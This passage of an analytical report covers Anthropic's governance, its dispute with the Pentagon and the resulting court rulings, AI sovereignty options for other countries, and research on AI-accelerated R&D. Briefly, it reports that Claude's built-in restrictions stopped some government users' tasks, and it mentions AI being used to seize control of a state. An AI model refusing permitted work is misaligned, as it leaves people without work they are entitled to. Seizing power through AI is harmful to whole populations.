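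Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and SpaceX's public offering concentrated power with Elon Musk. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes at its parent company through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors when the company reorganised in October 2025.

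A board may be unable to use its formal power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Skilled researchers are scarce, so staff who are willing to leave together can sometimes force the directors to reverse a decision. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it tried to remove a popular chief executive.

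Meta's experience suggests that the law can influence a company even when its shareholders have failed to. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, but in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject.

### Suppliers and customers

Suppliers have more influence over Anthropic than most of its shareholders do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from SpaceX's AI business, a competitor that Musk controls, over terms that run into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

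SpaceX can't simply demand changes to Anthropic's models while a contract is in force, but it could bargain hard over a renewal. Anthropic's deals to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and a similar amount with Google reduce this risk, but they also make it harder for Anthropic to delay a model or turn away a large customer. Anthropic also expects to depend on a limited number of customers, which gives the biggest ones some bargaining power over prices and terms.

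### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the later dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing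 law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

A military operation in January 2026 worsened the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Pentagon officials complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told them that the company had no objection to it.

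On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The contractor ban was potentially far more damaging than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.3 percent of its revenue at the pace of early 2026.

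In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In April, one of them, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

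### Why two courts disagreed

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was hostile.

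Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and found that the Pentagon had excluded it for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant sabotage and deception, and that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security threat if it disliked the contractor's terms.

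The rulings also emphasise different facts. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government eventually dropped its claim to the contrary. But the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) points out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

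Both courts can be right about the technology, because the Pentagon controls the copy it already has, while Anthropic decides how to train the next model. The Pentagon can test and reject that model, but then it has to keep using an old one or find another supplier. Since frontier models fall behind within months, a delivered copy gives a government only temporary independence from the developer.

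For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the California ruling stops it from making contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

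### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's supporters argue that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* therefore claims that a supplier's ability to withhold or change a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that has to work when a commander needs it, but it also applies to many ordinary products. The National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. To remove this risk completely, a government would have to train its own frontier models.

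Anthropic's argument implies that a developer should be able to refuse dangerous uses of its product, especially where the law is out of date. A developer knows more than its customers about how a model fails. But the same principle would protect a company whose limits were arbitrary or self-serving. Voters also can't remove Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

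Congress could settle much of the disagreement by restricting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to choose the limits. Until then, much would depend on the administration's interpretation of existing law if the Pentagon's position prevails, or on Anthropic's founders if the company's does.

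### What the White House accord requires

Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. Leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company training frontier models is supposed to monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

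None of the accord's four steps requires a developer to submit a model to government officials or wait for their approval before release. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of that company's board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

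Officials can still learn about a model early if its developer chooses to tell them, but a briefing does not give them the power to stop a release. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos before making the model available outside the company in April 2026, when Anthropic was already fighting the government in court.

### Lobbying and influence

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord helps the companies that signed it, because its measures may eventually become law and the signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress copied the accord, smaller developers would have to pay for a system that the largest companies designed around their own practices.

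Lobbying could plausibly work this way, but the accord is weak evidence that the companies got what they wanted. In September, Anthropic's Amodei had called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills. The accord's terms are weaker than what either company had publicly supported. Either their lobbying failed or they had never expected stricter rules. Trump also had his own reasons for avoiding regulation.

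The companies also influence policy through the arguments they make. When industry witnesses tell Congress that AI is a contest between hostile countries, restrictions on American developers look like help for China. In the Pentagon case, industry associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. They had their own interest in the outcome, since the government could use the same law against other suppliers.

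The companies can still face federal investigation despite their friendly relations with the White House. On September 30, the day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over incidents involving their agents. According to AI Central, the commission plans to compel executives to testify.

### Choosing who gets the strongest models

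Developers also have considerable power over their customers, because they decide who gets a new model first. Anthropic gave Mythos to partners it chose, and later to parts of the US government. They could use it to look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, while everyone else had to wait.

Now that the United States has repealed its control on exporting model weights, developers largely decide which foreign customers get their models and on what terms. A foreign bank or ministry that can't get access can do little about it, since the developer usually has no duty to sell.

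### Are governments or companies stronger?

Governments arguably have power over the leading AI companies because they control law and territory. A frontier developer needs data centers, electricity and staff, all within some government's reach. The US government can investigate a company, exclude it from public contracts or restrict its exports, and American courts often defer to the executive on national security. No company has comparable powers over a state, though someone could possibly use AI to seize control of one.

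But the Pentagon dispute also suggests that the government depends on Anthropic. The administration gave the military six months to stop using Claude, even though it described the company as an immediate threat. By mid-April, less than two months after Trump ordered agencies to abandon Anthropic's products, news reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos. Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the exclusion, and its reported valuation rose above $900 billion.

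The government has more bargaining power when more developers can do the same work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the government. The government can probably replace any single developer for most tasks. Mythos was harder to replace because its cyber capabilities were unusually strong at the time.

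If one developer moved far ahead, or stopped releasing its best models, officials would have more reason to force it to cooperate. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but didn't, so no court has ruled on whether officials can use the Act to force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. Governments outside the United States and China have much less leverage, because the leading developers are mostly beyond their jurisdiction and their countries have few alternatives of their own.

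## What can countries without leading AI developers do?

Countries without a leading AI developer can still use excellent models, but mostly on terms that foreign companies and governments set. They risk losing income from making AI, reliable access to it, and influence over how it behaves. Many governments have responded by seeking AI sovereignty, the ability to build, host or control the AI systems their country relies on. Almost none of them can become fully independent, so they have to decide which of these losses they most want to avoid.

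### Income, access and influence

The OECD finds that a country can become more productive by using imported AI while capturing only a limited share of the market rents, the extra profits developers earn when they face little competition. Suppose a country's hospitals pay a foreign developer $10 million a year for a model that saves them $50 million. They are $40 million better off, although the developer's profits go abroad. If the developer raised its price to $45 million, the hospitals would still benefit from buying the model, but by only $5 million.

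Countries that import AI depend on competition between developers to keep prices low. As long as prices keep falling, missing out on the income from making AI may be a smaller problem than it seems. Having a national developer doesn't guarantee high profits either, since even Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026.

Access became a pressing concern on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models the company had released days earlier. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, a problem Anthropic considered minor. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*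 (2026).

DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the US government refused Britain's request for an exemption. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The US government lifted the order on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because the ban affected only two models and lasted only 18 days, most customers could use an older Claude model or a competitor's in the meantime, but it still showed that the US government was willing to cut off close allies.

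Developers decide which requests a model refuses and which languages it handles well. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Governments can regulate the models companies sell in their markets, and the European Union has long hoped that foreign companies would follow its rules everywhere. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that Europe increasingly sees control over infrastructure as a greater source of power than rules. The EU also delayed and temporarily weakened its AI Act after member states worried that it would hold back European developers.

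### Why Hindi can cost more than English

More than half a billion people speak Hindi, over 6 percent of the world's population, but Hindi reportedly makes up only about 0.2 percent of one large training dataset. A model trained on such data has to use much of what it learned in English when it works in Hindi. This may work well for arithmetic, but less well for Indian law or a regional idiom that rarely appears in English. The OECD finds that most models still don't support many languages and perform significantly worse in languages other than English.

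Hindi can also cost more to process than English. Developers choose a model's tokens by looking for sequences of characters that are common in their data. A common English word usually gets its own token, while a Hindi word may take several. If the Hindi version of a document needs twice as many tokens as the English one, it costs twice as much at the same price per token. It also takes up twice as much of the model's context window, which limits how much text the model can process at once.

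Developers can reduce the extra cost by giving a model tokens designed for the language. Improving quality also requires more good text, such as schoolbooks and court records that aren't online. Few governments focus on collecting it. Only 5 percent of the state-backed AI projects launched in the first half of 2026 were about data, while 80 percent were about infrastructure, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

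### What governments are paying for

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts government-backed projects outside the United States and China meant to make a country more self-reliant in AI. By mid-2026, it had found 184 in 67 countries. India had the most, with 11, but 40 percent of the countries had only one.

GZERO Media cites a CNAS estimate that the number of such projects grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. CNAS's August 2026 figures imply that the total less than tripled, from at least 51 at the end of 2024 to 143 at the end of 2025. The fivefold figure may refer to new projects only, or to an earlier version of the data.

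Investment is much less evenly spread across countries than projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. Those totals include promised money as well as money already spent, so they reflect what governments plan to do more than what they have achieved.

The main options protect against different losses:

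| Option | Income from AI | Reliable access | Influence over models | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from American or Chinese companies | Little | Weak, as suppliers can cut it off overnight | Little, except for very large customers | Usage fees |
| Host foreign models at home | Some, from data centers | Better, if the host controls the chips and weights | Little | Chips and electricity |
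| Adapt open-weight models | Some, from applications | Strong for models already downloaded | Moderate | Local data and engineers |
| Build a national model | Uncertain | Strong, given enough chips | High | Weaker performance |
| Pool resources with other countries | Shared | Depends on the agreement | Shared | Agreeing on who pays and decides |
| Specialise in an input others need | Potentially high | Indirect, through bargaining | Indirect | Decades of investment |

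### Buying and hosting foreign models

Countries can get the best models most cheaply by buying access to them, and a large customer may have some bargaining power. India is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BCG, and has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. It also works with the United States on infrastructure, the EU on governance and the UAE on compute, so that no single partner can dictate terms.

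A country can also buy from both American and Chinese companies. This protects it if one government restricts exports, as Washington has done and Beijing has proposed to do. But BCG warns that the two countries' systems are becoming less compatible. Most software written for Nvidia's chips, for example, needs rewriting before it can run on Huawei's.

Hosting AI systems domestically keeps sensitive data within a country's borders. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government AI cloud uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and is meant to keep official data in the emirate. But the cloud's operator, Oracle, is an American company, so Washington could still put pressure on it. Chatham House warns of "sovereignty-washing", in which large foreign companies use artificial legal separations to present their existing products as local.

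Data centers can also become military targets. In early 2026, Iran targeted some of the data centers that large American cloud companies owned in Gulf Arab countries, partly to undermine those countries' plans to diversify their economies through AI.

Foreign investors often provide the money as well as the technology. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes French plans that rely on the Japanese investor SoftBank, which may invest up to €75 billion in data centers in France. France would get construction work and local computing capacity, but SoftBank would presumably expect much of the profit.

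### Adapting an open model or building one

A government that wants some influence over a model's behaviour can train an open-weight model further on local material and run it on its own machines. It can keep using the weights even if relations with the developer's country break down. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which models they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, according to CNAS. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen.

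Countries that adapt foreign models face the risk that companies will stop publishing good ones. Meta and Alibaba have both kept recent flagship models closed. Further training also leaves some of the original developer's choices in place, because most of a model's general knowledge comes from pre-training.

Partly for these reasons, more governments are paying for models trained from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. One of the larger ones is South Korea's A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom built with government support. It has 519 billion parameters and a vocabulary that covers Korean, English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

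Pre-training A.X K1 took about 73 days on up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 provides about as much computing power as an H100, so this was less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Renting that many chips for 73 days would cost about $8 million, assuming $3 per chip per hour. Many middle-income countries could afford that, though they would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

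All of these from-scratch models are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The comparison doesn't show that Apertus could match the best closed models, but an office that can't send its documents to a foreign company may not be able to use those models.

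### Macron's third way

Macron has proposed that countries build a frontier model together. In September 2026, he called for a "third way" and invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool compute and investment, according to GZERO Media. Mediafax's *Macron îndeamnă lumea să reziste „abuzului de putere al imperiilor”*, a Romanian report on his speech to the United Nations, says the model would be open-source and that he did not want any country to become a "vassal" of a great power.

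There may be enough compute for this. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 18 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, or roughly 3.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. A coalition that could use a tenth of this compute would have 360,000 H100 equivalents, about a fifth of what OpenAI used at the time. It would have trouble getting much more, because American cloud companies own some of these chips and Chinese developers rent others.

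The political problems look harder. Members would have to decide where to put the data centres, whose languages to favour and who gets the chips when there are too few. Publishing the model would reassure members that no partner could cut them off, but countries that had paid nothing could use it too, so each government would have some reason to let the others pay. French support could also change when Macron's presidency ends in 2027.

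Companies have made more progress with smaller partnerships. Canada plans to rely less on American technology providers, and its leading AI developer, Cohere, announced a $20 billion combination with Germany's Aleph Alpha. On December 3, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight European companies would work together on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that ASML and the French developer Mistral will build computing capacity, while ASML, BMW, Siemens and Airbus plan chip design centers.

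Macron acknowledged that these projects had no timelines or budgets yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Mistral expects revenue of at least €1 billion in 2026, while OpenAI is earning nearly $50 billion a year.

### Becoming hard to replace

A country can also specialise in something that AI developers everywhere need. ASML in the Netherlands makes lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes chips. According to BCG, South Korea makes about 80 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and about half of the general-purpose processors at the largest hyperscalers use designs from Britain's Arm. Specialising may be the best way to earn money from AI, since Gahntz expects chip and compute providers to do well however the market for models develops.

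Few governments can deliberately create a company like ASML. Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026) argues that ASML grew out of decades of engineering, patient investment and relationships with suppliers, rather than a sovereignty programme. A country starting today would also have to guess what AI development will require in twenty years.

A country that controls a chokepoint may not be free to use it. The Netherlands banned ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China after pressure from the United States. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) cites the ban as evidence that Europe does not control the geopolitical limits on its own technology. ASML also relies on American components, and Taiwan relies on American military support, so neither government could easily threaten the United States.

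Such a threat would also work too slowly to end a sudden ban like the one in June. An order to disable a model takes effect the same day. If ASML stopped delivering machines, chipmakers would struggle to build new factories, but data centers would keep running and American developers could release new models for some time.

### Is AI sovereignty worth the money?

Estimates of the cost of European independence differ widely, mainly because they cover different things:

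| Source | Estimated cost | What the money would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| CEPA | €500 billion ($582 billion) over ten years | Match American companies in cloud computing and AI |
| European Commission | €320 billion over ten years | Strengthen autonomy in cloud computing, AI and chips |
| EuroStack proposal | €300 billion | Build European options for every layer of digital technology |
| ECIPE | $157 billion to $1.2 trillion a year | Close the investment gap with the United States by 2050, 2040 or 2030 |

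GZERO Media's "close to $600 billion" comes from the first figure, a rough estimate that could be off by 40 percent in either direction. Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google DeepMind, calculated it for CEPA, a think tank. The estimate is probably too low for its stated purpose, since four American companies expected to spend more than that on capital investment in 2026 alone. Lundblad thinks Europe should instead spend about €300 billion on partnerships with many countries, so that none of them could cut it off.

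CEPS (2025) made the case for EuroStack, but ECIPE's *The EU's Trillion Dollar Gap in ICT and Cloud Computing Capacities* argues that catching up would drain money and skilled people from the rest of the economy. The EU is unlikely to provide most of the money itself. According to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025), a proposed EU fund would set aside only about €55 billion for digital technology.

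Protection from a foreign ban could not justify this spending by itself. The Commission's €320 billion comes to €32 billion a year. If the chance of a ban were 5 percent a year and the money did nothing but prevent the damage from one, the spending would break even only if a ban would cost Europe €640 billion. That is almost 4 percent of the EU's annual output, and an 18-day ban on two models would cost far less. But new data centers would also earn money and serve local companies, so the spending could be worthwhile even if a ban did less damage.

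The second common criticism is that national data centers run on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects tracked by CNAS, a think tank, which argues that these projects only shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. But installed chips keep working after a ban, so a country that owns some has more time to respond than one that uses closed models through an API.

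Owning some chips and keeping copies of open-weight models is much cheaper insurance than replacing the whole AI stack. At 64 accelerators per copy, a cluster the size of Abu Dhabi's could run about 60 copies of Kimi K3. That could keep courts, hospitals and ministries going while a government negotiated, though it wouldn't supply a whole economy.

Governments can also waste money by forcing people to use worse products. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) warns that the gap between frontier systems and the alternatives is widening, which would make it more expensive for Europe to shut out foreign suppliers. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* adds that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive.

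The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is narrower than some of these criticisms suggest. It would make governments assess the risks of depending on foreign suppliers, and exclude non-EU companies from some public contracts. According to the Centre for European Reform (2026), the official reason for the exclusion is to prevent foreign spying or a sudden cut-off of services, rather than to promote European firms. Those security concerns make it easier to justify excluding foreign companies from handling a defence ministry's files than from running a city's parking app.

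The European Commission wants European cloud providers to double their share of the European market to 30 percent. According to Agence Europe, it estimates that public authorities could save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, much of it by buying services jointly. The cost for a large administration, such as a ministry, would be €16.6 million to €18.6 million. The savings forecast comes from the institution proposing the law, and moving existing systems could cost more than expected.

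The United States could reduce demand for such programmes by making access to its models more dependable. CNAS recommends that Washington do this and help other countries build their own systems with American technology, because even close allies will not accept complete dependence.

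## Could an early lead become permanent?

So far, competitors have usually matched the best AI models within months. Some researchers think this could change once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The leader's systems would then be the best at that work, so it could pull further ahead with each version. It might use its lead to outproduce other countries or build weapons they couldn't counter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage.

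An early lead could become permanent only if AI speeds up research and keeps doing so, rivals fail to copy the results, and the leader turns its better models into power before the gap closes. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up research. Claims about the later steps rest mostly on economic models and guesswork.

### What six months is worth

The gap between a leader and a follower in AI can widen even if the follower stays exactly six months behind. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Effective compute is the computing power used to develop AI, adjusted upwards as methods become more efficient. At that rate, a leader six months ahead has about 3.2 times as much of it as the follower. If the pace doubles for both, effective compute grows tenfold every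 six months, and the same lead gives the leader ten times as much as the follower.

If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the lag starts to grow only after six months, because until then the follower is still matching results that the leader achieved at the old pace. The follower is nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two, when the leader is ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Measurements of the lag would therefore be slow to show that a leader was pulling away, even if it released every model immediately.

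### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

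The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Internal models made a large difference to the result. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared.

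METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because the figures came from quick polls on Slack, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

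Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree.

The main estimate also depends on METR's choices. Different ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that Anthropic prepares its models less for benchmarks than its competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

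The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier speed-up that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. One new method can raise the pace for a while without setting off a self-reinforcing process, which is a reason for caution about long extrapolations. METR found that Anthropic's AI still worked mainly as an assistant and couldn't make the most important contributions to training on its own.

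Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The secrecy may be sensible, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

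In August, Anthropic published a risk report that METR thought understated the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended stock filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

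METR examined only one company, so its findings don't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors. OpenAI is also working on an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. Chinese developers can also use AI to write code, including inexpensive open-weight models. During the year in which Anthropic apparently doubled its pace, the best open-weight models stayed within months of the best public ones. No outsider has been able to compare internal models across companies, which would be the real test.

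### When would progress sustain itself?

If AI systems could do every task in AI research, software that was twice as efficient would let a developer run twice as many of them on the same chips to look for the next improvement. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work to find than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which effect is stronger. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Otherwise it slows down, although it may still be much faster than today.

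Davidson and Houlden use r for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Historical data can provide a rough estimate of r. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency doubles about every six months. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 2, and if it doubled every three months, r would be 0.5. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

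The time needed for each doubling then follows a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p is smaller when extra researchers add less, for example because they duplicate one another's work. The results below use p = 1 and a first doubling of six months. A smaller p would make the doubling times change more slowly.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
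|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so they can't rule out a slowdown. They also expect a large initial jump, because they imagine AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20 percent chance that ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe.

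The most serious technical objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this, but others give it more weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that a compute bottleneck could cut the returns to research effort by about two thirds, which would put r below 1. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much their progress depends on compute. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. This is plausible, but the largest experiments may keep growing as models do.

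A compute bottleneck would slow every country down, but it would slow the United States least, because it now has the most chips by a wide margin. Without a bottleneck, the leader could advance faster, but a Chinese developer with far fewer chips might have an intelligence explosion of its own a few months later. The case for a runaway American lead is therefore strongest if compute matters enough to hold China back but not enough to stop progress from accelerating.

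Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects all this to take much longer. Davidson and Houlden cite earlier work in which Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms much more than tenfold. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That would leave followers more than a decade to build chip factories and copy methods. But Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident and changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks.

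Even an explosion would end once software reached its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before then. After the leader reached those limits, a follower could keep improving and eventually catch up. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to gain something that followers couldn't copy.

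### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Economic growth is one way to do this without attacking anyone. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output, about the American share, and grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The rest of the world starts with three times as much output, so the country reaches half of the total after:

ln(3) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 17 years

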